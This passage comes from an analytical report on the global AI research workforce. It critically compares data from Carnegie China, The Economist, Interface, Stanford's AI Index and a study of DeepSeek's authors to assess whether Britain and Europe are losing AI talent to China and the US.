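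A large student share predicts a large supply of new graduates over the next few years, but not how many will stay in research, how good they will be, or where they will work. A British university or company could still hire some of them, although the high retention rate at NeurIPS suggests that most will stay in China.

Future Campus quotes Hook's report as saying that "the US is overwhelmingly losing talent to China". This is hard to reconcile with the Carnegie Endowment's finding that few Chinese-born NeurIPS authors left the US between 2019 and 2025. Both could be true if most of the researchers leaving publish outside the top conferences or arrived in the US after 2019. Neither finding covers departures from Britain or the EU.

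### The EU's patents

Hook warns that the EU "risks falling behind in translation and visibility", where translation means turning research into products and other practical uses. The main evidence for weak translation is that the EU produces few patents for the amount of research it does. China outpaces the US tenfold on some indicators of patents and company research.

Patents are a doubtful measure of how well a region turns AI research into innovation. According to Future Campus, Hook also argues that the US leads in this because of close links between its universities and industry, and Ellis reports that the US still has the strongest AI startup scene. If the US can lead with a small fraction of China's patents, a low patent count doesn't show that the EU is bad at using its research. European patent law also excludes computer programs as such, which discourages some filings. The EU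 may well have a problem turning research into innovation, but the number of companies it creates and the money they raise would be better evidence.

### China as Britain's and the EU's main research partner

Hook found that China is the top collaborator in AI research for Britain, the EU and the US. Researchers in Britain and China often write papers together, even as newspapers describe their countries as rivals for talent. A Chinese scientist who once would have moved to London may now stay in Beijing and work with a London group. A headcount would show one fewer researcher in Britain and miss the collaboration.

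China's large research output explains some of this. The country publishes about 44% of the AI papers from outside Britain, so it would probably be Britain's largest partner even if British researchers chose their co-authors at random. To show that the relationship is unusually close, Hook would need to find more joint papers than would be expected from the two countries' output.

China's larger output also makes the relationship unequal. If Britain and China wrote 500 papers together in a year, these would make up 18% of Britain's 2024 output but only 2% of China's. Hook finds that China needs collaboration less than its partners do. DW reports that, across all sciences, Chinese researchers held 45% of the leading roles in joint US–Chinese studies in 2023, up from 30% in 2010.

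The EU collaborates a lot internally but less with the rest of the world, which Hook considers a weakness. This finding depends partly on treating the EU as one country, so that a paper by researchers in Paris and Munich counts as internal, while one by researchers in Paris and London counts as international. Britain's European and Chinese partners all count as international. If Britain stopped collaborating with China, it could lose papers and citations even if no researchers left.

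## Carnegie China's study of where leading researchers train and work

Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, traced where 10,280 authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference had studied and where they worked. The study, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, continues MacroPolo's tracker. They report that 41% of these authors worked in China, 34% in the US, 6.9% in continental Europe and 3.0% in Britain. Ma and Yang write that Europe "falters", but most of their figures show its position holding roughly steady.

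### Who is in the sample

The 5,823 papers in the study had 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang took the authors' degrees and jobs from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter this information themselves. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) reports that Ma and Yang used AI coding tools to process the data and that people checked the results. *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), an article in 헤럴드경제 미주판, the American edition of a Korean business newspaper, explains that the 10,280 are the authors whose undergraduate and graduate histories were both known.

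MacroPolo's samples were much smaller but random, so every author was equally likely to be included. Carnegie's sample leaves out the 60% of authors without complete histories, who may well differ from the rest.

The researchers left out could be older, for example. A doctoral student has little to put in a profile and will probably include a first degree, while a professor may start with the doctorate or the first job. If so, the sample has too many students, who make up a larger part of China's AI workforce than of the West's. Someone who took every degree at one university may also list only the last one. The sample would then have too few people who never moved, and retention rates would come out too low.

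### China passes the US as a workplace

China's share by country of work rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. China's share by country of origin rose from 46.3% to 57.4%, and the American share fell from 19.8% to 13.3%. The conference accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of authors working in the US probably grew by nearly half despite the fall in the American share.

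The US kept 89% of the researchers who took their first degrees there, South Korea 77%, China 69% (compared with 57% in 2022) and Europe 60%. Britain is not among these four, so either its rate was below 60% or Ma and Yang left it out. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma describes both push and pull factors and says pay at Chinese AI companies is now close to Silicon Valley's.

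These figures are a better test of City AM's suggestion that Chinese researchers now stay at home instead of moving to Britain or Europe. Among authors with Chinese first degrees, the share working in China rose by 12.1 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The share working in the US fell by 10.6 points, from 31.8% to 21.2%, and the share working in all other countries fell by 1.5 points, from 11.6% to 10.1%. The 2025 share for those other countries is close to the tenth that The Economist's figures imply. Because the group grew as a proportion of all authors, its members in these other countries still rose from about 5.4% of all authors to 5.8%.

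China's lead has also widened in Digital Science's broader count of active researchers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives newer totals of 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the US, up from 30,000 and 10,000 in the 2025 report. With those totals, China would have more researchers than the US, Britain and Europe combined, as City AM claims, unless the EU and Britain together had grown from about 25,000 to 37,000. That is unlikely, although China's 70% increase in about a year suggests that Digital Science also changed how it counts.

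### Comparison with The Economist's figures

The Economist and Carnegie report similar retention rates for China (68% and 69%), but Carnegie gives China a larger share of researchers, both by country of work (41%, compared with The Economist's 37%) and by origin (57%, compared with 51%). The next table compares Carnegie's shares by country of work with those from The Economist's count of first authors.

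| Country of work, 2025 | The Economist, first authors | Carnegie, authors with full histories |
|---|---|---|
| China | 37.3% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.4% | 34.2% |
| Europe without Britain | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| South Korea | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Britain | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Singapore | 2.7% | 2.6% |

Some of the gap in origin may be chance, because The Economist's 51% has a margin of error of up to 4 points. But missing histories could explain all of it. If 51% is correct, and 45% of authors with Chinese first degrees have complete histories on OpenReview but only 35% of other authors do, Carnegie's method would put China at 57%. The Economist searched for degrees manually, which should make its sample less prone to this problem, so the true share is probably closer to 51%.

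The longer author lists on Chinese papers also affect the figures for country of work. For every 100 authors in China, Britain has 10.7 in The Economist's count of first authors and 8.7 in Paper Copilot's count of all authors, but only 7.5 in Carnegie's sample.

Author lists can't explain the second drop, from 8.7 to 7.5. Perhaps fewer people in Britain enter their full histories. Or Carnegie may have counted some researchers in Britain under the US, if Ma and Yang kept MacroPolo's 2019 rule of counting company researchers by their employer's headquarters. The US figures fit the second explanation, since Paper Copilot counts 75 authors in the US for every 100 in China and Carnegie counts 84.

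Continental Europe has the largest gap in the table, and its cause is unclear. Carnegie's sample is more likely to be missing a lot of people who work in Europe, making its 6.9% too low, than to be using a different definition of Europe. Leaving out Switzerland might explain part of the gap, since it would lower The Economist's 11.8% to 9.6%, but Ma and Yang probably include Switzerland because they call ETH Zurich a European institution.

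### Europe's shares barely changed

Carnegie counts Britain separately from Europe, although Ma and Yang name Oxford and ETH Zurich as two European institutions that have dropped out of the ranking of leading institutions. They describe Europe as a slightly more attractive place to work than in 2022, which implies that its share of researchers by workplace rose slightly to 6.9%. But its share by origin fell from 7.2% to 6.4%, and China's retention rate has passed Europe's.

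The fall in Europe's share by country of origin is small enough to be chance. Carnegie's 2022 sample had about 3,150 people, since the 1,460 with Chinese first degrees made up 46.3% of it. Even if both years' samples were random, the margin of error on the change in Europe's share would be about one percentage point, and the fall was 0.8 points. The slight rise in Europe's share by country of work is no more certain.

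Europe's share by origin fell by only about a ninth, while the US share fell by a third and India's fell by slightly more than a third, from 6.2% to 4%. Because the conference roughly doubled in size, the number of authors with European first degrees probably grew by three-quarters or more.

Ma and Yang write that the US and China are "extending their lead", which is true only of the two countries together. Their combined share of leading researchers rose from 66% to 71% by origin and from 73.5% to 74.8% by country of work, and China accounts for the whole increase. The American lead over continental Europe by origin shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 6.9.

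Continental Europe may have gained more of these researchers than it lost. About 658 people in the 2025 sample had European first degrees. Some 60% of them, or 395, still worked in Europe, so about 263 had left. About 311 of the 706 people working there must have come from elsewhere. In 2022 Europe had probably lost slightly more than it gained, since 7.2% of authors originated there and a little under 6.9% worked there.

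These moves happened over whole careers, not in 2025 alone, and the calculation assumes that Carnegie counts the same countries as Europe at each stage. A surplus of about 50 people could also disappear in a slightly different sample. But a 60% retention rate doesn't by itself mean that a region's number of researchers is shrinking, because arrivals can replace those who leave.

The retention rate also depends on how Europe is defined. Carnegie's definition excludes Britain, so a researcher who moves from Munich to London counts as having left. If a fifth of the 312 researchers in Britain took their first degrees on the continent, counting them as having stayed in Europe would raise the rate from 60% to 69%, the same as China's.

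Many of those who leave for good probably leave for graduate school. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) cites MacroPolo figures for 2022 showing that 80% of researchers who went to graduate school in the US stayed there to work, and 90% of those who went to graduate school in China stayed in China. A European who goes to California for a doctorate is therefore unlikely to come back soon, and Europe's retention rate may depend as much on its doctoral places as on its jobs.

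### MacroPolo's results for 2019 and 2022

*Where do top-tier AI researchers work today?* (2020), a chart from the annual State of European Tech report, shows 14% of MacroPolo's 2019 sample working in Europe, including Britain. MacroPolo's figure for continental Europe was 10.2%, which implies a British share of about 4%, or roughly 26 people.

A companion chart, State of European Tech's *Where do top-tier AI researchers come from?* (2020), shows that 22% of the researchers took their first degrees in Europe. The drop from 22% to 14% is a loss of about a third. Some of that loss may only reflect how workplaces are classified, because the chart of workplaces also classifies them by headquarters.

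Continental Europe, like Britain, became a slightly stronger destination for leading researchers between 2019 and 2022, according to MacroPolo. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, also gives results for a much smaller group that MacroPolo considered the top 2%. The share of this group working in Britain rose by 2 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, while the share working in America fell from 65% to 57% and the share working in France fell steeply. A change of 2 points in such a small group may reflect the moves of only a handful of people. MacroPolo cautioned in *Regional Dives* that its samples for some European countries were very small.

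MacroPolo's figures can't be joined to Carnegie's in one series, because the two sources give different figures for 2022. Joining them would show continental Europe's share falling from 10.2% in 2019 to 6.9% in 2025. But MacroPolo reported a rise up to 2022, and Ma and Yang reported another rise after it. If both are right, the share should now be above 10.2%.

| | MacroPolo, 2019 | MacroPolo, 2022 | Carnegie, 2022 | Carnegie, 2025 |
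|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in continental Europe | 10.2% | above 10.2% | below 6.9% | 6.9% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| First degree from the US | 20% | 18% | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| First degree from South Korea | 2% | 2% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

The South Korean figures for 2019 and 2022 come from The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. Carnegie's figure for 2022 is more than twice as high, even though both describe the same conference. Carnegie also ranks Singapore's Nanyang Technological University 29th among institutions for 2022, although MacroPolo's published ranking had only 25 places. Ma and Yang have apparently recalculated the 2022 results using their new method.

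Carnegie China calls its work a continuous study covering six years, but there is a break in the data. The break hardly affects the results for China, whose two sets of 2022 figures are within a percentage point of each other. It affects Europe's much more, and only Carnegie's own comparison of 2022 with 2025 is sound there. Britain's share was about 4% in 2019 and 3.0% in 2025, but this doesn't show a decline, because the first figure is based on so few people and the second comes from a different kind of sample.

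### Oxford and ETH Zurich drop out of the ranking

The institutional ranking must count where researchers work rather than where they trained, because Google came first in 2022, Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten, and none of them awards degrees. Stan also describes it as a ranking of workplaces, and 헤럴드경제 미주판 reports that it goes by the institutions authors belonged to. Ma and Yang, however, describe KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, as third in "producing" top talent, which sounds like a count of graduates. A large doctoral programme helps a university's ranking, since its students count as working there.

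We therefore can't tell from the fact that Oxford and ETH Zurich dropped out of the 30-place ranking how many leading researchers took their first degrees there, or whether their research groups shrank. An institution could add many authors and still lose its place to others that grew faster.

Most of the institutions known to have climbed are in Asia. KAIST rose from 15th to third, the National University of Singapore from 25th to 13th, and Nanyang from 29th to 16th. China had two universities in the top ten in 2022 and five in 2025. Among American institutions, Google fell from first to seventh, and Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Microsoft and Meta left the top ten.

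Ranking institutions by size also favours countries whose researchers are concentrated in a few places. Singapore has fewer researchers in Carnegie's sample than Britain, 271 against 312, but it has two universities in the top 20. Britain's researchers are spread across Oxford, Cambridge, several London universities and company laboratories, so each institution can rank lower despite the larger national total.

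## Workforce and migration data for Britain and Europe

Conference papers provide little information about people who build AI systems but never publish. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank Interface, counts people by their jobs instead. Desmarais (2026), in *Which European countries are attracting the world's top AI talent?*, reports that Britain ranks third in the world in the study's data, behind the US and India, with roughly 145,000 AI professionals.

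Interface left China's domestic workforce out of that ranking because it relies on public career profiles, mostly from professional networking sites that few people in China use. Its numbers may show whether Britain's or Germany's AI workforce is growing, but they can't be used to calculate either country's share of the world total.

### Interface's count of AI researchers and engineers

The profiles come from Revelio Labs, an American company that compiles them along with job adverts. Its September 2025 data cover about 616 million people, of whom Interface identified 1.6 million as working in AI. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then read profiles and sorted people into three tiers:

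- Tier 0: people in non-technical jobs in the AI industry, or with an interest in AI but a job in another field.
- Tier 1: software developers and data scientists who use basic machine learning at most.
- Tier 2: AI researchers and engineers, whose jobs involve developing, applying or researching deep learning, the technique behind today's language and image models.

Only the people in tier 2 resemble the researchers in the conference counts, and they are a small part of the total. Germany has about 117,000 AI professionals. Just over 17,000 of them are in tier 2, the fourth-highest number of any country covered, including more than 3,000 in Munich and 2,850 in Berlin.

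Interface writes that Germany is "closing in on the UK" in tier 2, but its text gives no number for Britain. The British number must be above Germany's 17,000. It would be about 21,000 if Britain had the same proportion in tier 2 as Germany, but it is probably lower, because Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025), which introduced the classification, found a lower proportion in Britain than in the EU. Tier 2 also requires a current job, which may favour Germany, because German doctoral students usually have employment contracts and British ones usually live on stipends.

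The tier 2 numbers are rough estimates. Interface tested the model on 100 profiles that people had classified by hand, and it got 80% of them right. Because the test was so small, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. If the model recognised 80% of Germany's real tier 2 workers but also wrongly put 10% of everyone else in that tier, about 11,000 of the 17,000 people it counted there would be mistakes, and the real number would be about 7,600. If it wrongly included only 5% of everyone else, the real number would be nearly 15,000.

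Interface argues that totals for a country are more reliable than the label on any one person. That is true if the model's mistakes cancel out, but not if it tends to wrongly promote people into tier 2. Comparisons between countries are more reliable than any single number, provided the model makes the same mistakes everywhere.

The country totals are also inconsistent with the world total. Desmarais reports nearly a million AI specialists each in the US and India, which together exceed the 1.6 million that Interface gives for the world. Perhaps the country totals include an adjustment for people without profiles, or the 1.6 million leaves out tier 0.

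### Germany up by 65%, France down by 45%

Interface compares the September 2025 data with data from April 2024. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* reports that tier 2 grew by 117% in Italy, 87% in the Netherlands, 65% in Germany, 38% in Spain and 28% in Sweden, and shrank by 9% in Poland and 45% in France. The Netherlands now has the most tier 2 workers per head in the EU. Amsterdam has 2.46 per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 3.34 in San Francisco.

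These swings are large enough to doubt. France is unlikely to have lost nearly half its AI researchers and engineers in 17 months, when Paris still has dozens of AI laboratories and hundreds of start-ups. French visas for skilled foreigners fell in 2025, but only by 8%. Science|Business itself warns that some of the changes could come from the method.

Revelio's data covered 659 million people in 2024 but only 616 million in 2025. Interface found 1.6 million AI professionals both times, though its earlier study covered 31 countries and its later one covers 84. Unless AI employment fell sharply somewhere, either Revelio or Interface has probably changed whom it counts.

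Sampling error could add to the problem. For the 2025 study, Interface classified 1,000 randomly chosen profiles from each country. If it did the same again, the margin of error on a tier the size of Germany's would be about 15% in each year, and about 20% on the change between them. Poland's fall could then easily be due to chance. Germany's rise would be too large for chance to explain, and the 36% growth in the number of German AI start-ups in 2025 also supports it. A rise in Germany is therefore believable, but the 65% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

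### What a larger locally trained share means

Interface also found that the share of AI professionals who took their first degrees locally rose from 46% to 49.8% in Germany, from 50.2% to 59.1% in Finland, from 32.7% to 35.8% in Switzerland and from 44.6% to 47.9% in Norway. These figures cover all AI professionals, not just tier 2.

Interface takes the rise in the locally trained share as a sign that these countries are getting better at keeping people. But that share is a percentage of the people working in a country, not of its graduates, so it doesn't measure retention. It can also rise because universities produce more graduates or because foreign-trained workers leave. For example, if 46 of 100 workers in Germany have German degrees and eight of the others leave, the locally trained share rises to 50%, even though the number of locally trained workers hasn't changed.

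Interface makes this argument about France, where the locally trained share also rose, and blames the rise on a shrinking pool of foreigners. A rising share counts as good news in one country and bad news in the other. Distinguishing the two cases would require knowing whether the number of foreign-trained workers rose or fell.

For Germany it probably went up, if the workforce grew roughly as fast as Interface reports. The Indian-trained share of the AI workforce also rose, from 7.7% to 8.3% in the EU as a whole and from 21.9% to 29.8% in Ireland. The share trained in China fell in every major destination Interface studied. Desmarais describes this as China producing fewer AI workers, but it could equally mean that more of them stay in China.

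Interface gives no locally trained share for Britain in its text. Such a figure would be harder to interpret because about 18% of bachelor's students in Britain come from abroad, compared with 8% across the OECD's mostly rich member countries and 4% in the US.

### Movement between the US and Europe

Interface reports that, for the first time in years, more AI workers are moving from the US to Europe than the other way. If true, this would bear directly on whether Europe is losing AI workers.

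The finding appears to come from Revelio Labs' *From Silicon Valley to the Seine* (2026), which covers tech workers in general, so a database administrator at an accountancy firm counts as much as a machine learning researcher. Science|Business also describes the finding as being about tech workers, not AI specialists, and says the margin is very small. "Europe" here includes Britain and Switzerland.

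The reversal happened because moves between Europe and the US have fallen in both directions since 2023, and moves to the US have fallen more. Suppose that 1,000 people a year used to leave Europe for the US and 800 came the other way, and that now 500 leave and 510 come. Europe would have gone from losing 200 people a year to gaining 10, even though 290 fewer arrive. That is still an improvement for the size of Europe's workforce, but it depends on Europeans staying, and some of them may be staying because American tech companies cut back on hiring after the pandemic. They could start leaving again when the jobs return. The US added a $100,000 fee to its main visa for skilled workers in September 2025, too late to explain the shift.

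According to Revelio Labs, France had the largest net gain of tech workers from the US, followed by Switzerland, Spain and the Netherlands. Arrivals from the US are growing fastest in Britain and Switzerland. Oddly, Interface's count, which also uses Revelio's profiles, shows France losing 45% of its AI researchers and engineers. Both could be right if France is attracting ordinary software developers and losing AI specialists, but a change in how profiles were classified seems at least as likely an explanation.

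People who move to Europe tend to be mid-career or senior. Some keep the same employer, so their move adds to Europe's workforce but not to the staff of a European company. Catherine Schneider, a researcher at Interface, told Science|Business that she had spoken to tech workers trying to transfer from their companies' American offices to European ones.

Interface also cites a doubling in the share of US workers who switch to a job abroad, from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. According to CBS News, the figure covers workers in every field, both foreign-born and American, and includes people who work remotely from abroad for an American company. It is very weak evidence about Europe, because an Indian engineer who goes home to Bengaluru would raise it as much as an American who moves to Berlin.

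Revelio's data suggest the opposite for researchers. Learning News' *US PhD graduates turn away from Europe despite rising demand* reports that the share of people with new US doctorates who take their first job in Europe keeps falling, even though European employers are advertising more jobs that require a doctorate. Slow salary growth in Europe is part of the reason. These graduates come from all subjects, so AI could be an exception, but they resemble the people in the conference counts more than the average tech worker does.

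### The AI Index's authors and inventors

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts people by what they have produced. Its data come from the company Zeki, which identifies "AI authors and inventors" from research, datasets and new models. This group is narrower than Interface's 1.6 million AI professionals but broader than tier 2, at least in Germany, where Zeki finds almost three times as many people as there are in tier 2. Like Interface, Zeki leaves out China.

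The table gives Stanford's figures for 2025. The number of people with doctorates in each country is the total multiplied by the percentage who have one, and the last column converts Stanford's monthly averages into yearly totals.

| | AI authors and inventors | Per 100,000 inhabitants | With a doctorate | Net gain from migration, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | 92,600 (42%) | +312 |
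| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | 12,500 (26%) | −29 |
| Britain | 34,370 | 50 | 17,600 (51%) | +62 |
| France | 18,820 | 27 | 7,700 (41%) | +1 |
| Netherlands | 13,960 | 78 | 4,200 (30%) | −22 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110 | 4,400 (44%) | +3 |

Germany is well ahead of Britain in these figures, both in total and per head, whereas Interface puts Britain ahead on both. The two sources therefore differ on which country has Europe's largest AI workforce.

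Britain has the highest percentage of AI workers with doctorates of any country in the data, and about 5,000 more of them than Germany. Per head it has nearly as many as the US. Germany's records are less complete, with 24% of people in an "other" category for education, compared with 14% in Britain. But even if nobody in Britain's "other" group had a doctorate, more than two-fifths of Germany's would need one for Germany to catch up. Britain therefore seems to have fewer people working on AI than Germany but more trained researchers, which fits its slightly larger number of first authors at NeurIPS.

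Switzerland ranks first in the world per head, just ahead of Singapore, and it also ranked first per head among the European countries at NeurIPS. France does badly on both measures for a country of its size.

#### Very small flows

Stanford reports net migration as a 12-month rolling average, with Britain at 5.17 and the US at 26.0. The unit is almost certainly people per month, because every country's 2025 figure multiplied by 12 is a whole number, allowing for rounding.

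Britain's gain of 62 people was the largest in Europe and second only to the US's among the 21 countries shown. Stanford HAI names Saudi Arabia and Denmark among the few countries with a net gain, but doesn't mention that Britain's was larger. Still, 62 people are only 0.2% of Britain's total, and at that rate migration would take decades to change the size of the workforce noticeably.

The German figures are harder to reconcile with Interface's. A 65% rise in tier 2 means about 6,700 more people in 17 months. Science|Business writes that Germany "attracted" thousands of researchers, but Zeki finds that slightly more people left Germany in 2025 than arrived. Interface's *Germany's AI Divide* (2026) also mentions earlier research that found a net flow of AI workers from Germany to Switzerland, Britain and the US. If Germany's workforce has really grown so much, most of the growth must have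 come from new graduates and from people already in the country who moved into AI jobs or added deep learning to their profiles. The same goes for the Netherlands.

The migration figures may be too low. Zeki can detect a move only once new work or a new employer appears in its records, which could take a year or more. If so, the latest figures will always understate both arrivals and departures.

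#### The 89% fall in moves to the United States

According to Stanford's summary, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. These figures imply a fall of about 45% over the first seven years.

However, the chart that appears to accompany this claim on Stanford HAI's web page *Research and Development* shows net flows. If the 89% comes from that chart, it describes arrivals minus departures, not the number of people moving to the US, so the fall could reflect more people leaving as well as fewer arriving. The American net gain also didn't fall steadily from 2017. It peaked at about 325 people a month in 2022, which would be well above the 2017 level that the 89% implies (about 236), and then fell to 26. Some of the last drop may also be due to delays in the records.

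Even if the true fall is smaller, the US has clearly become less attractive to AI researchers. There is little sign in these figures that Europe has benefited. The American net gain was about 3,600 people a year smaller in 2025 than at its peak, while Britain, Germany, France and Switzerland together gained 37. Over the same period India's large net loss shrank to about 200 people a year. Many people who would once have gone to the US seem to have stayed at home instead of moving to Europe.

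The summary also says that the US is "still home to more AI talent than any other country", but Zeki doesn't count China. The US is far ahead of the countries Zeki does count, with more than four times as many people as India. Without China, the ranking can't contradict the Carnegie Endowment's finding that more leading researchers now work in China than in the US.

### A growing workforce and a falling share

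*EU's AI talent grows quickly as Ireland climbs start-up rankings* (The Brussels Times, 2026), based on a European Commission release, reports that Europe has three times as many AI professionals per head as China and that its pool of tech talent is growing faster than America's. European officials often cite figures like these in response to worries about AI talent.

Both claims could be true while Europe's share falls. China has about three times as many people as the EU, so a threefold lead per head would give the EU roughly the same total as China. Neither claim compares Europe's growth with China's. Digital Science's count of active researchers in China rose by 70% in about a year, and although some of that may come from a change in method, a European workforce growing by 20% or 30% a year would still lose share. The threefold lead would also be too high if it rests on career profiles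 like Revelio's, which miss many people in China.

Stanford's figures can be used to check Britain's share outside China. The 21 countries in its data have about 523,000 AI authors and inventors, and Britain has 6.6% of them. At NeurIPS in 2025, Britain had 6.4% of the first authors who worked outside China. The two sources count very different people, so their close agreement is reassuring. Interface's 2025 study estimated that China has nearly half of the world's AI experts. If that is right, Britain's 6.6% share outside China is about 3.3% of the world total, between Carnegie's 3.0% and The Economist's 4.0%.

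The figures don't agree for every country. Germany has 9.3% of Stanford's authors and inventors but 5.8% of the first authors outside China. South Korea has 1.1% of the authors and inventors, about a sixth of Britain's share, but more first authors than Britain. Zeki presumably misses many Koreans, which may inflate European countries' shares even before China is added.

Neither source shows whether Britain's share has changed. Stanford gives totals for 2025 only, and Interface's two datasets are too different to compare with much confidence.

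### Engineers as a stand-in for researchers

Within Europe, the number of AI engineers in a country only partly matches its number of leading researchers, so workforce data is of limited use for tracking research.

| | AI workforce | NeurIPS first authors per million inhabitants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | most authors and inventors per head in the world | 14 |
| Britain | largest AI workforce in Europe, according to Interface | 3.3 |
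| Germany | tier 2 up by 65% | 2.5 |
| Netherlands | most tier 2 workers per head in the EU | 2.1 |
| Italy | tier 2 up by 117% | 0.9 |

Switzerland is strong on both measures. The Netherlands has the densest tier 2 workforce in the EU and, on that measure alone, would appear to be overtaking Switzerland, but it has fewer first authors per head than Germany. Italy has very few first authors per head, although its workforce is growing fast.

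The German workforce shows why the two measures differ. Of the 117,000 AI professionals, Interface finds about 11,000 in education, mostly at universities, and 9,000 at research institutes. Another 27,000 work in IT services and about 17,000 in the car industry, industrial manufacturing and electronics. Even in tier 2, few people publish at the top conferences. Paper Copilot counts 924 NeurIPS authors at German institutions in 2025, or about one for every 18 people in the tier. Tier 2 includes both people who invent new kinds of model and engineers who adapt existing ones, for example to find scratches on car doors.

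A count based on jobs can include engineers at the leading AI companies who rarely publish. But it puts them in tier 2 with everyone else who works with deep learning, so a large rise in that tier wouldn't show whether Britain or the EU had gained any of the people those companies compete to hire.

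## DeepSeek and the researchers who train and stay in China

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023, released a model called R1 in January 2025 that performed about as well on reasoning tasks as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best American models. The company has since become the standard example of what China can do with researchers who never left. The careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers show that a laboratory can build a leading model with a mostly home-grown staff, though Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates the case when it describes the team as "entirely educated in China".

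Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced those careers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. Amy Zegart is a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and Emerson Johnston was then a master's student there. They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, for the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex records the institution that each author gives on each paper, and they put these affiliations in date order to see who had moved between countries. In June 2026 they published an update through the Hoover Institution that adds two later papers.

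| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Never affiliated outside China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Affiliated in the US at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors of every paper who were never affiliated outside China | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |

A little over half the authors never left China, and that share has barely changed as the group has grown. The 2026 percentage leaves out 85 authors with no known affiliation. The share would be 65% if all of them had spent their careers in China and 41% if none had. The true share is probably closer to the higher figure, because such authors tend to be junior and to have published little.

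The home-grown share is lower among the 31 people who contributed to every paper. It fell from half to about a third of them in a year. American ties also became more common in the whole group. DeepSeek may be hiring more returnees as it becomes famous, but some of the change probably comes from the catalogue.

### How far to trust the career histories

Like Dimensions, the database behind Digital Science's headcount, OpenAlex can combine the work of several people with the same name into one profile. It links DeepSeek's authors to Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and FuelCell Energy, among other American institutions. Four of the 201 authors appear never to have studied or worked in China, which is odd for people writing papers at a Chinese company. The average author has 61 publications. Zegart and Johnston take the long publication records as evidence that DeepSeek's staff were more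 experienced than newspapers had reported, but merged profiles would also produce long records.

Many of the authors are also not researchers. Of the 197 people listed on the paper for DeepSeek's V3 model, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance. Someone who has never published before is especially easy to confuse with another person with the same name.

The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China. Zegart and Johnston list 18 core contributors and give foreign affiliations for at least four of them: Daya Guo, Dejian Yang, Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao. Both findings could be right if the four went abroad only for visits or internships. But Yang, who helped build DeepSeek's coding models, is listed as having worked for the British arm of Pharmaron, a drug research company, so mistaken identity is at least as likely.

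Mistakes of this kind make the staff look more international than they are. But a student who took a master's degree in London and published nothing there would wrongly count as never having left China. Overall, 54% is more likely to be too low than too high.

### The authors with British or European ties

Zegart and Johnston don't say how many authors had trained or worked in Britain or elsewhere in Europe, but they name five:

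- Erhang Li, who trained in Britain and the US and has an affiliation with Intel in Britain.
- Daya Guo, whose record includes Microsoft Research in Britain.
- Dejian Yang, through Pharmaron.
- Y. Q. Wang, who studied at Mainz in Germany.
- Kuai Yu, who went from the US to the Netherlands, then to Singapore and China.

Their breakdown of where the authors were in 2025 adds at least three more, since it includes one each in Ireland and Poland and more than one in Britain. That makes at least eight of the 201, or 4%, compared with 49 who had American ties. The true number could be much higher, because another 41 authors had been affiliated abroad but never in the US, and most of them are unnamed.

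Several of the eight are doubtful. Li and Wang are among the four authors with no record of having been in China. Guo's British tie is to a company that also runs a large laboratory in Beijing, and the two are easy to confuse in a catalogue. DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that researchers passed through Britain or Europe on their way home and, if anything, suggests that few did.

### What the American-trained authors did next

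Of the 49 authors with American ties in the 2025 study, 31 have just one year in the US recorded in OpenAlex, and only nine stayed for five years or more. The most common path, which 19 of them followed, was to start in China, go abroad and return. Another 11 first appear in the US and ended up in China, and seven went from China to the US and stayed.

Johnston and Zegart write in their summary of the study that nearly 70% of the 49 now work in China. That would be about 34 people, and the other 15 were in the US in 2025, so almost nobody in this group moved on from the US to Britain or Europe. Most of the 13 authors in the update who spent at least five years in the US also returned to China, and a longer stay did not make a return less likely.

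Zegart and Johnston conclude that Chinese researchers who train in America "are not retained". Their data can't show this, because they started from people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the US, 900 stay, and 30 of the 100 who go home join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's staff would find those 30 and perhaps a handful of people still in America, even though nine in ten had stayed.

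To measure how many researchers leave the US, a study has to start with people there and follow them forward. Sheehan and Zhuang did this with the 100 Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdocs.

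With 100 people, the margin of error is about seven points, which is too small to change the finding that most stayed. Of the ten who went back, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. China can therefore gain a lot even when few people return.

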